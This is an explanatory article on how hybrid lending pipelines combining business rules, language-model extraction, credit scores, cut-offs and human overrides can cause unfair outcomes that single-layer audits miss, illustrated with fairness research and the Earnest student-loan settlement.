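# Oversight gaps in decision systems that combine business rules, learned models and prompts

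## How a hybrid decision pipeline works and who checks its parts

A hybrid decision pipeline is a sequence of hand-written rules, learned models, language-model steps and human reviews that produces one decision. Lenders use these pipelines to grant or refuse credit, insurers to handle claims, and software companies to operate AI agents, which are language models that act through tools. Each kind of component is a layer. A wrongful refusal or a misleading letter can come from any single layer, or from a poor fit between two layers that work well alone.

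Hybrid decision pipelines are easiest to see in lending, because bank supervisors have described them in detail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), describes underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) as automated, manual or a hybrid of the two. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student lender Earnest, describes one such hybrid in use. Earnest denies the allegations.

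Language models are the newest layer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative and increasingly autonomous systems. In a mortgage-industry survey reported by American Banker, 43% of respondents expected automated document uploads and asset checks to be among the most transformative technologies of 2026, and more than half expected the same of credit scoring and AI-backed underwriting. Adoption may lag well behind these expectations.

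### One application, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a bank for $10,000 over three years and uploads a payslip. The applicant, the bank and the sums are fiction.

Software first turns the image of the payslip into text. Finding the right figures in that text used to require a template for each layout. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, uses hand-marked positions for each figure on statements from six banks, and warns that the method may do worse where formats vary a lot. A language model needs no template and works from a prompt, the written instructions and context it receives when it runs. The code around the model, called the scaffolding, builds the prompt, gives the model its tools and permissions, and acts on its output. Here the scaffolding does little more than insert the payslip text into the prompt, check the format of the answer and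 store it.

*Janus* (2026), a paper on verifiable records for language-model agents, includes the prompts of a small loan pipeline. The intake prompt requires exactly five fields, including the requested amount in euro cents, which the model must leave empty if the application does not state it clearly. Without such strict instructions, a model may return the same date as 2024-06-03 in one answer and 3rd June 2024 in the next, an example from *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents* (2026), and later layers cannot use data whose format changes.

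Getting the format right is easier than interpreting the figures. A model also has to know which payroll fields are taxable wages and which are deductions before or after tax, as *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems* (2026) points out. The applicant's payslip shows gross monthly pay of $4,000, taxable pay of $3,700 and $3,050 paid out. All three are "income" in some sense, but the bank's next layer needs gross pay.

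That next layer consists of business rules, which are instructions that people write and software carries out the same way every time. A knockout rule is a business rule that automatically rejects a case, whatever its score would have been. The bank has four knockout rules: applicants must be at least 18, earn at least $2,000 a month, ask for no more than $25,000, and spend no more than 40% of gross income on housing and debt payments.

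The last rule depends on a hidden estimate. According to the OCC's 2021 examiners' booklet *Retail Lending*, credit reports reliably show what a person owes but not always the monthly payment, so most banks estimate it with another rule, for example 1.5% to 2.5% of the outstanding balance. The applicant owes $12,000 on credit cards. Rent, a car loan and the likely payment on the new loan add up to $1,360 a month. At 1.5%, the rate this bank uses, the cards add $180 and the total is 38.5% of income, which passes. At 2.5%, they would add $300, the total would be 41.5%, and the bank would refuse the application before computing a score.

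Some business rules are written into prompts instead of rule software. One version of the underwriter prompt in *Janus* limits personal loans to 5,000 euros, so the limit depends on a language model applying it rather than a program comparing two numbers. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in which a language model extracts rules from the bank's lending policies, then checks corporate loan files against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations.

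An application that passes the rules goes to the learned model, which uses credit history and details from the application to produce a score, a number that predicts how likely the borrower is to default. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in the credit card manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, explains how developers build traditional scoring models. They collect past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. They then identify the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad and assign points to each. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have turned out, so the developers have to assume it. Newer machine-learned models replace the table of points with something more complex, but they still produce a number.

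A score mostly ranks people. Turning that ranking into probabilities requires calibration, because the same score can correspond to different default rates at different banks. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which the credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20, but the bank sees five in 20.

The applicant scores 648. People choose the cut-offs, the scores at which the decision changes, and a bank can have more than one. TurnKey Lender's *Setting Up Rules*, a manual for lending software, gives an example with a soft cut-off of 660, below which a person must review the application, and a hard cut-off of 500, below which the software rejects it. The invented bank uses the same two values, so a person must review this application. A price table, which pairs ranges of scores with interest rates, gives a rate of 15.9%. The OCC lists four results that automated systems of this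 sort aim for: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The applicant gets a recommended approve, and the file goes to an underwriter.

The underwriter notices that the payslip marks the job as temporary, a detail missing from the extracted fields, and declines the application. This is an override, a human change to what the rules or the score recommended. Overrides exist to bring in information that the scoring system does not consider, but the FDIC regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off.

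US law requires the bank to send an adverse action notice, a letter giving the specific reasons for a refusal. The underwriter picks a reason code for temporary employment, and software puts the matching sentence into the letter. If the score alone had caused the refusal, the software would have had to work out the reasons from the model, which is harder.

### Who writes and approves each layer

| Layer | Who writes it | How often it changes | Who normally approves a change |
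|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and scaffolding | Engineers or a vendor | At any time, including when the supplier updates the language model | Often the product or engineering lead |
| Business rules | Credit policy staff | Policy about once a year, settings as needed | Credit committee for standards, delegated managers for settings |
| Score | Model developers or a vendor | When performance drifts | Management, after independent validation |
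| Cut-off and price table | Credit risk and pricing managers | When targets for growth or losses move | Management, within the board's risk limits |
| Human review | Credit policy staff write the guidelines, underwriters apply them | Guidelines about once a year, judgment with every case | Credit committee for guidelines, a holder of lending authority for exceptions |
| Notice | Compliance staff and programmers | When the law, the rules or the model change | Compliance or legal department |

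The rows for prompts and notices describe a common division of labour, though firms differ. Supervisors' texts provide more detail on the other rows. According to the OCC, the credit committee reviews and approves underwriting standards, and boards typically review lending policies once a year or after a material change. Lending authorities set out who may approve a loan or grant an exception to policy, often with limits that rise with seniority.

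Settings can change much faster than policies. In TurnKey Lender's software, a user can turn off a rule with a check-box and change a threshold by typing a new value. The OCC expects the criteria for automatic approval to match the bank's written guidelines, to be approved by the appropriate level of management, and to have an audit trail. To find out whether the rules in use match the approved ones, a reviewer has to check access rights and record-keeping, because a test of the model would not show it.

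Managers can also move the cut-off quickly without changing the model. They set it by weighing the revenue from more approvals against the cost of more bad accounts. The FDIC notes that when a model's performance slips, adjusting the cut-off is one of the most common remedies and often the easiest. Rebuilding the model takes so long, and relies on such old data, that the FDIC asks in the same chapter whether scorecards are antiquated on the day they go into production.

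Prompts have no comparable tradition of committees and annual reviews. In their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC leave the governance of generative and agentic AI to each bank, so who approves a new sentence in the payslip prompt depends on the bank.

### The pipeline as a formula

Write *x* for the record that the first layer produces from the documents and the credit file. Then:

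Approve = R₁(x) × R₂(x) × … × Rₙ(x) × [S(x) ≥ c] × (1 − A)

Each R is a business rule and equals 1 if the application passes it and 0 if not. S is the score, and c is the cut-off, the lowest score the bank will consider, here 500. The square bracket equals 1 when S is at least c. A equals 1 if a reviewer objects and 0 otherwise, including when nobody reviews the case. The bank approves an application only if it passes every rule, meets the cut-off and draws no objection from a reviewer. This applicant passed four rules and met the cut-off, but a reviewer objected, so the product is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

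Because the terms multiply, a single zero means refusal, and an excellent score cannot make up for a failed rule. The learned model supplies only S. People choose the rules, the value of c and the objection A. Two of the four rules, the minimum income and the 40% limit, use the income that the language model read off the payslip, so a misread figure can cause a refusal whatever the score. The formula does not include the price table and the notice, which use its result. It also does not include underwriter overrides. Some lenders let an underwriter approve an application that the rules or the score would reject, and the underwriter's decision then replaces the product.

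### The checks

People use the names of the checks loosely. PYMNTS reported that the US Treasury has published an AI lexicon for financial firms, regulators and technology suppliers because of "inconsistent terminology".

Model validation is a bank's independent check that a model is sound and performs as intended. It generally comes before the model's first use, and the Federal Reserve divides it into examining the design, comparing the outputs with actual outcomes, and continuing to monitor the model after launch. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or agent does on set tasks. For example, the evaluations in the payroll paper test whether language models identify the right fields and then do the arithmetic exactly.

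A bias audit compares outcomes between groups of people, often using the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the bank approves 54% of applicants in one group and 42% in another, the ratio is 42/54, or about 0.78. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, though it does not prove discrimination. An auditor can calculate the ratio on final decisions or on the output of a single layer, and readers need to know which one the auditor used to interpret a published figure.

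An end-to-end audit examines outcomes at every stage of a pipeline, from entry to final decision. A bank's internal audit department usually has a different task for models, which the Federal Reserve describes as judging whether the bank's controls over them are rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation. Legal regulation consists of statutes and official rules that forbid some outcomes, such as discrimination, require some steps, such as the notice, and hold the firm accountable for violations.

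Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, sorted the fairness literature by stage of building a machine-learning system. They found that most research focused on statistical modelling, with much less on how developers frame the problem or what happens after deployment. The pipeline they studied produces a model, which is only one part of the pipeline that handled the loan application, so a narrow focus on modelling would miss even more of that longer sequence.

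Gaps in outside oversight may not matter much, because a lender that validates its models and is liable for whatever its pipeline does to applicants has good reason to look after every layer. The opposing view is that lenders are held liable late and only for harms that somebody notices, and that a mistyped threshold or a wrong reason code can go uncorrected for years if checking it is nobody's job. Much of this disagreement depends on whether each check would have examined the layer responsible for a harmful outcome, which can be looked up.

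## How parts that pass their own tests can cause harm together

Sometimes every layer works as its owners intended and the pipeline still treats people wrongly. Small disparities can multiply across layers, and people rejected early can be missing from every later test. One layer can misinterpret the data it receives from another, and a change to one layer can alter the effect of another that nobody touched.

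### Small disparities multiply

A hypothetical lender screens applicants through three layers: business rules, a score with a cut-off, and a document review. The table shows results for 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Each pass rate is the share of applicants who passed a layer out of those who reached it.

| Layer | Pass rate, group A | Pass rate, group B | Impact ratio | Remaining, group A | Remaining, group B |
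|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 90% | 76.5% | 0.85 | 900 | 765 |
| Score | 60% | 51% | 0.85 | 540 | 390 |
| Document review | 95% | 85.5% | 0.90 | 513 | 334 |
| Whole pipeline | 51.3% | 33.4% | 0.65 | 513 | 334 |

The three layers have ratios of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, so a bias audit of any one layer would show a ratio above 0.8 and no warning sign. The ratio for the whole pipeline is the product of the three, or 0.65. For the pipeline to reach 0.8, three layers with equal ratios would each need about 0.93, and five would each need about 0.96.

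This multiplication is exact only if each layer's rate is measured on the people who reached that layer. An auditor who tests every layer on the same full set of applicants can find equal rates at each one and still miss a difference in the combined result. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two groups that both pass a check 75% of the time. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing, while in the second group half the people have a 50% chance and the rest always pass. If everyone gets two attempts and needs one pass, the success rates are 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second. If everyone has to pass twice, as in a lending pipeline, the rates are 56.25% and 62.5%, so the first group does worse.

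Compounding is the easiest of these problems to detect from outside, because comparing the groups' final approval rates (33.4 divided by 51.3) requires no knowledge of the layers. A firm that has to answer for those rates has a reason to find the problem. To do so, it needs to know each applicant's group and count everyone who applied, including people the rules rejected immediately.

### What the proofs establish

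In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower, Strauss and colleagues proved a version of the multiplication rule that applies to qualified people. They call a decision (1 + ε)-equal opportunity if qualified members of a protected group get a favourable result at least 1 + ε times as often as qualified members of the majority. If the first stage meets this definition with a factor of 1 + ε and the second with 1 + δ, the whole pipeline meets it with (1 + ε)(1 + δ). For example, if qualified members of the protected group succeed at least 1.1 times as often at the first stage and 1.2 times as often at the second, they succeed at least 1.32 times as often overall.

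The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. The first stage is fair among people who are qualified for the final decision, and not just for the first stage.
2. The second stage is fair among qualified people who passed the first.
3. Nobody gets a favourable final decision without passing the first stage.

Bower and colleagues call the first assumption troublesome. In their hiring example, someone may have the skills for a job but a poor résumé because nobody taught them how to write one. An interview stage that is fair to everyone with a good résumé can be unfair to people who would do the job well. Similarly, a lender's knockout rule can be fair among applicants who satisfy the bank's policy but unfair among those who would repay. The third assumption fails wherever an underwriter can override a rejection.

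Dwork and Ilvento mostly study fairness for individuals instead of groups. They start with a measure of how different two people are for the purpose of a decision, from 0 (identical) to 1. A decision is individually fair if any two people's chances of success differ by no more than this measure.

Suppose two applicants differ by *d*, and each of two stages uses the full gap that this allows. The first applicant passes the stages with probabilities p₁ and q₁, the second with p₂ and q₂. If the stages decide independently, the gap after both is:

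p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ = d × (q₁ + p₂)

The gap is larger than *d* whenever q₁ + p₂ is more than 1. With *d* = 0.1 and pass rates of 90% and 80% at both stages, the final chances are 81% and 64%, a gap of 17 points when the fairness limit is 10. With pass rates of 30% and 20%, the final chances are 9% and 4%, so the gap shrinks to 5 points and the pipeline passes, but the ratio between the two applicants' chances falls from 0.67 at each stage to 0.44 overall. Whether a strict pipeline gets fairer or less fair as layers are added can therefore depend on whether the auditor measures the difference between the applicants' chances or the ratio.

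Dwork and Ilvento's general theorem covers decisions that require success at every stage. It applies if two stages can distinguish between some pair of people at least as strongly as the final outcome should. In that case, somebody could build stages that are each fair alone but unfair together. The theorem doesn't show that every real pipeline is unfair. Its definition of fairness also requires an agreed measure of similarity between people, which lenders don't have. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge that this requirement is the main practical barrier to using the definition.

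The stages often have different purposes, which makes the problem worse. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay their own way, five need a quarter of the tuition and three need all of it. The aid office offers each student a full package with the same probability. Both offices treat the students equally, but the two who can pay are certain to be able to attend, while the other eight can attend only if they happen to be offered aid.

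Letting rejected borrowers try another lender can widen the gap between their chances of getting a loan. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, one person has a 50% chance of acceptance at each of two institutions and another has a 1% chance at each. Their chances of at least one acceptance are 75% and about 2%, so the gap grows from 49 points to 73. Dwork and Ilvento also found that if everyone already has at least an even chance of one acceptance, adding another fair institution that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the system fair. This result doesn't cover people with poor prospects everywhere.

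Later work found that the damage can be unlimited when a stage compares people with whoever else is left. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, give a simple example. A company divides candidates into teams, hires one team at random, and then promotes everyone on it if it is a particular team and nobody otherwise. Separate audits of hiring and promotion would find nothing wrong, because each candidate has the same chance of being hired and teammates are always treated the same. But promotion depends entirely on the initial division into teams. A similar problem arises when a reviewer approves the best ten files in each day's batch, because an applicant's chances depend on how many other files are in the batch and how good they are.

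### When a later layer makes up for an earlier one

Disparities at different stages can also cancel out. Bower and colleagues describe a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, that interviews 20 people and hires two. In one scenario, the interview stage selects minority applicants at a third of the majority's rate, and the hiring stage then selects minority interviewees at three times the majority's rate. The expected hires are 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants, which is 2% of each group. An audit of interviews alone would find severe discrimination against minority applicants, and an audit of hiring alone would find it against majority applicants, although the final rates are equal.

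Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components are not a safe basis for judging the whole system, whether the verdict is positive or negative. Firms can reasonably cite this conclusion against audits that single out one layer. But the equal final rates also hide the fact that the interview stage turned away minority applicants who deserved an interview. Favouring other members of their group later does not help those applicants.

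Newer work on language models uses such corrections deliberately. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers systems that fetch documents for a language model to use in its answer. A retriever selects the documents, and a reranker orders them. The paper argues that correcting the reranker alone can make the final output fair. However, no later stage can recover a document that the retriever left out.

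The same limit applies to the invented lender. After the rules and the score, 390 of group B's 1,000 applicants remain. Even if the lender approved all of them at document review, and still approved 95% of the remaining group A applicants, the final ratio would be 390/513, or 0.76. The lender could then reach 0.8 only by refusing more people from group A. In the hiring example, the expected number of minority candidates interviewed is 0.71 per round, so in many rounds there would be no minority candidate to favour at the hiring stage.

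Unfairness in separate parts is also unlikely to cancel out by luck. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes this point about separate AI systems that are each slightly but tolerably unfair. If they decide independently, the same people may lose out each time. Designers who plan the systems together can sometimes make one system's unfairness offset another's. In a bank, that would require credit policy staff, model developers and reviewers to compare their numbers.

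### Rejected applicants and missing outcomes

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine called verification bias. Doctors who study the accuracy of a diagnosis may know the truth only for patients who were chosen for testing. In a lending pipeline, every layer before the loan removes people from the repayment data, including layers that have nothing to do with the model.

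Unknown loan outcomes can far outnumber known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from the online lender LendingClub. In the paper's sample for 2012, LendingClub made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. Repayment outcomes are therefore known for only 14% of applications. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could, based on these data alone, have been anywhere from 2%, if none of the rejected applicants had defaulted, to 89%, if all of them had.

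A single rule can account for most of the applicants missing from a model's training and test data. LendingClub had a hard floor on credit scores, and Bücker (2026) found in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that the lowest score among loans from 2014 was 662. About 66% of the declined applications, more than a million, had scores below that. A model trained and tested on the funded loans could have excellent test results without anyone knowing how it would perform on those applicants.

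To measure how misleading such results are, researchers need data from a lender that approved some loans at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used such data from Monedo, a consumer lender. In a simulation they ran first, testing on accepted applicants gave a predicted default rate of 1.4% among newly approved borrowers, when the true rate was 21%. The errors were smaller but still substantial on Monedo's real loans, where testing on accepted applicants misjudged the model's AUC by about 0.12. AUC measures ranking ability on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. They cut the error to 0.01 by including the rejected applicants, using a rough prior estimate of each one's chance of default and averaging over many simulated outcomes.

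Manual overrides make it harder to correct for missing data on rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, whom staff may reject despite a good score. If the model's data do not include the judgment, they contain no explanation for why these applicants are missing. In simulations where a hidden characteristic drove the overrides, the new evaluation method became less accurate, though it still did much better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

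#### Can lenders fill in the missing outcomes?

Reject inference methods estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In a simple version, developers train a model on accepted applicants, use it to label each rejected applicant as a likely good or bad borrower, and train a new model on both groups. *Reject Inference* (2025), a research abstract from the University of Edinburgh, reports that some people attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others see moderate gains.

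The results from Monedo partly support both camps. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine methods. Five ranked below ignoring the rejected applicants, and the worst was to assume that every rejected applicant would default. The best, which they designed, reduced the share of bad loans among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%. They consider better evaluation much more promising than better training.

Some checks on rejected applicants are circular. *AI-BAAM* applied a model built on approved businesses to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low risk, which the paper takes as a sign that the rejections reflected real credit risk. The check can show only that the model's scores match the earlier underwriters' decisions, because nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

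Bücker gives a mathematical reason why the gap is hard to close. One standard correction needs a "shadow variable", a characteristic that helps predict default but had no influence on approval once the other characteristics and the outcome are taken into account. No characteristic qualifies if the lender approves people by a scorecard, the scorecard is the best possible one of its type for predicting default, and any other influences on approval are unrelated to the applicants. Under those conditions, any characteristic that could improve the scorecard is already in it and therefore influences approval.

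The proof allows for an exception where a characteristic predicts default only in combination with another, in a way that a simple scorecard cannot represent. Extra policy rules do not create further exceptions, because they make approval depend on the applicant's characteristics in more ways.

Bücker tested the idea on 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them. An earlier study that Bücker co-wrote had used months at the current address as its shadow variable. That variable had almost no influence on approval, but it was also almost useless for predicting default. As a result, a good borrower's odds of acceptance could, by an approximate calculation, be anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded characteristics.

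The more direct solution is to lend to some of the people whom the pipeline would reject. In experiments on three datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Accuracy was best without any such loans, so a lender that looked only at its model's accuracy would see no reason to make them. A bank also cannot make experimental loans to people the law forbids it to lend to, so some rules will always exclude people on whom the pipeline's decisions cannot be tested.

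Without an experiment of this kind, retraining may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a small example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of person, all of whom have the same outcome. Each new batch of data then shows the same outcome as the last and contains no evidence about anyone else.

Missing outcomes for rejected people affect some fairness tests more than others. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities in a model's errors using only accepted people. Comparing approval rates, as the impact ratio does, avoids the problem because it does not depend on repayment. But it requires a record of everyone who was turned away. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports on an audit of a Barcelona employment agency where this record was missing for candidates left out by search software.

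### Faulty handoffs

Data can also change meaning between layers. Suppose a lender has no minimum-income rule, but income affects an applicant's score. One applicant earns $4,000 a month from a small employer whose payslips have an unusual layout.

1. The prompt tells the language model to leave a field blank if it is unsure. The model does not recognise the label for gross pay and returns a blank.
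2. The scoring software accepts only numbers, so an old business rule replaces blanks with zero. When somebody wrote the rule, applicants typed in their own income, and a blank usually meant that they had none.
3. The learned model calculates a score from an income of zero. In its training data, people with no income often defaulted, so the applicant gets 480 instead of 648.
4. The hard cut-off is 500. The software rejects the application and sends an adverse action notice that gives insufficient income as the reason.

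Each part meets its specification. In an evaluation of the language model, a blank would count as correct, and as better than an invented figure. The rule does what its author wrote. Model validation could confirm that the score is accurate for people who really have no income. The error is in the step from "unknown" to "none", which neither the team that wrote the prompt nor the team that validated the score had any reason to test.

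Errors like this one will affect some people more than others, because unusual payslips are more common in some jobs. If 1% of group A and 10% of group B have such payslips, the handoff alone has an impact ratio of 90/99, or 0.91, which would pass an audit. Adding it before the three layers in the earlier table, with their pass rates unchanged, would lower the pipeline's ratio from 0.65 to 0.59.

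Mismatched fields are common in real credit data. According to *Hidden Tails*, LendingClub's file of rejected applications records the amount each person asked for, while its file of issued loans records an amount that the credit department may already have reduced. The two files also record credit scores differently. Bücker's reconstruction of the earlier German study revealed errors including a duration variable with different categories in the accepted and rejected files. This error did not change the conclusions, but it had gone unnoticed through publication and more than a decade of use.

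Missing values often cause trouble. *SMART*, a paper on gaps in credit data, warns that they can lead lenders to misclassify borrowers, and that people often handle them with simplistic methods such as deleting incomplete records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the choice of method can also affect fairness. *Hidden Tails* takes a safer approach by filling a missing number with the median and adding a separate marker that the value was missing. A model can then treat an unread payslip differently from an income of zero, if its training data contained enough unread payslips to learn from.

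The applicant knows the stated reason is false and may complain, but to the lender the case looks like an ordinary refusal of someone without income.

### An unchanged model with a new effect

In the previous section's example, a score of 648 sent the file to an underwriter because the soft cut-off was 660. If managers lower the cut-off to 640 to save on reviews, the same score leads to automatic approval, and nobody notices that the job is temporary. The model has not changed, and its validation report is still correct.

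Changing a cut-off can also change how a score affects different groups. At a cut-off of 600, 80% of one group and 72% of another might pass, for an impact ratio of 0.90. At a cut-off of 660, the rates might be 50% and 35%, for a ratio of 0.70, even though the model ranks everyone as before. An impact ratio therefore describes a score at a particular cut-off, and it no longer applies once a manager changes that cut-off.

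A less visible effect of a new rule is that it can change which applicants a model scores, even though the model itself stays the same. If the bank raises its limit on housing and debt payments from 40% to 50% of income, the model starts to score applicants whom the old rule always rejected. The model has no repayment data on them, and its validation covered only applicants who passed the old rule.

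The cut-off can affect how much a validation result should be trusted. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the harm from training only on accepted applicants grew as the lender accepted fewer people. In their analysis, using the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%, which supports the view that a well-run lender would want to fix the problem without a regulator's help.

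Repeating every test after every change would be safe but slow. Dwork and colleagues argue that evaluating a pipeline only as a single unit would lock it into one strategy, when employers, for instance, often need to adjust pay as the market changes. Such an evaluation also gives little guidance on how to design any one stage. They propose describing in advance the set of policies that a later stage may use, and designing the earlier stage to stay fair under all of them, so that the two teams need to share only that description.

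A bank could borrow the idea by, for example, validating a score for every cut-off from 620 to 680 and every debt limit up to 45%, and requiring a new test outside those ranges. The mathematical guarantee would not automatically carry over. It depends on the similarity measure that lenders lack, and it does not hold if managers switch policies because they dislike a particular person's result.

### Research on pipeline-aware fairness

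Black and colleagues want developers to look for the source of a disparity before they try to remove it. In their pipeline-aware approach, a team that finds an unfair result lists the choices that might have caused it, such as what the model predicts or which data it learns from. The team then changes one choice and tests again, repeating this until the result is acceptable. The usual alternative is to adjust the finished model until a fairness measure improves, which can leave the cause in place.

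Black and colleagues use the online lender Upstart to illustrate the drawback of a narrow search. In 2020 Upstart agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to investigate possible racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then looked for a less discriminatory model by trying different combinations of input variables. They found one that predicted somewhat less well, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think that tools for examining the other stages might have produced a better model sooner, though nobody has tested this on Upstart's data.

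People can know that the other stages matter and still fail to find the fault. One member of the team gave 37 graduate students, all of whom had studied machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm. The students then chose real domains and tried to explain a harm in each, but many could not connect the harm to a plausible cause. The group working on finance blamed developers' biases, and several groups proposed "human oversight" without considering what the humans would do. The students had only half an hour and no access to the systems, so professionals might do better, but Black and colleagues report similar difficulties among practitioners they have worked with.

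Later work has started to combine remedies from different stages. *The more the merrier* (2025) applies pairs of fairness methods to credit scoring to try to achieve more fairness or accuracy than one method would alone. The first method in each pair adjusts the training data, and the second changes either the training process or the model's output. Both act on the score, however, so neither can help an applicant whom a knockout rule rejects.

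## Eligibility rules, overrides and denial reasons in lending

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about nearly every layer of its lending pipeline. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office put the use of AI in the headline of its press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegations in the settlement concern an eligibility rule, a scorecard with weights chosen by people, underwriters' unrecorded decisions and denial letters that gave wrong reasons. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law, and it settled without a trial.

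Earnest mainly makes and refinances student loans, and made personal loans until 2020. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, its automated underwriting generally had three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". Earnest used different models across the stages, and the first two also contained knockout rules. The models' scores led to a recommendation on whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

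### An eligibility rule that ran before the score

Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. The rule ran at the prescreen stage, before people submitted a full application, so Earnest refused them without assessing whether they could repay. It applied to Massachusetts applicants for all three of Earnest's products. The Attorney General's Office alleges that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

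Earnest applied its rule before anyone had looked at an applicant's income, credit history or plans to stay. This weakens the defense a lender might offer for such a rule, that someone with a temporary visa could leave the country before repaying.

Testing the model alone would not have found this fault. A comparison of risk scores by national origin would have covered only citizens and green-card holders, and might have shown no difference. But anyone who read the list of knockout rules with fair-lending law in mind could have questioned this rule without any statistics.

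### A scorecard with hand-picked weights

Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. People chose the variables and weights that they hypothesized would predict default. The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic program or tool that Earnest uses for automated underwriting decisions, so the scorecard counts as one even though it was more like a set of business rules.

Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's refinancing model included the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. Each applicant got a subscore for this rate, which counted toward their total score. Two people with the same income and credit history could therefore get different scores because former students of one person's college had defaulted more often, and a lower score meant a worse interest rate. The Attorney General's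 Office alleges that the variable led to unequal approval rates and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants.

A test of the model alone could have found this fault if it compared groups. An accuracy test might have missed it, because a college's default rate may well help predict who defaults. According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact (worse results for a protected group under a rule that looks neutral) or for the effect of individual variables.

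The law firm Hudson Cook, in *No AI Law?*, reads the allegation as being about the lack of a test, not the use of public data. The remedy goes further than that reading suggests, because it bars Earnest from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any model, regardless of test results.

### Overrides without records

Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or the credit committee to approve any exception to a model's recommendation. But until 2018, according to the Attorney General's Office, underwriters could change approvals, refusals and prices at their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no written policy on how to weigh them and no set practice for recording exceptions. Some exceptions relied on a theory that certain degrees and jobs predict a high future income. An applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example,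 could get a cheaper loan than one priced on the score alone.

A single adjustment could move an application above or below the approval threshold, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that underwriters were misapplying the adjustments.

Testing a model measures the quality of its recommendations, but not of the underwriters' decisions that override them. Suppose a model recommends approval for 50 out of 100 applicants in each of two groups. Underwriters then approve ten more people from the first group and two more from the second. The model's impact ratio is 1, while the ratio for final decisions is 52/60, or 0.87. A reviewer has to compare each recommendation with the final decision to find this difference, and needs a record of the underwriters' reasons to judge whether it is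 justified.

The effects of these decisions may have outlasted the underwriters' discretion. Earnest launched loans for new students in 2019, and the Attorney General's Office alleges that the company designed the model for those loans, in part or in whole, to replicate its decisions on refinancing applicants. Credit models are usually trained on whether borrowers repaid. Training a model on past approvals instead treats every past decision as correct, and testing the model by its agreement with those decisions would be circular.

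Comparing approval rates between groups might still have revealed a disparity in the new model, but not its source. By 2019 the refinancing model no longer used the cohort default rate, and underwriters no longer had the same freedom. However, a model built to imitate older decisions could bring the effects of the default rate and the underwriters' earlier freedom into a new product. The settlement addresses one version of this problem by forbidding Earnest to use any model that replicates the green-card rule.

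### Denial reasons from a drop-down menu

When Earnest's staff manually refused an application, they chose one to three reasons for the adverse action notice from a drop-down menu in the company's database. Various versions of the menu lacked educational variables, although the models used a college's default rate, its rank and the type of degree, and these could cause a refusal. Employees who could not find the real reason on the menu picked a different one.

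Earnest introduced a model to generate reasons for its denial letters, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to determine why the underwriting model had denied the application, without any insight into how that model had reached its result.

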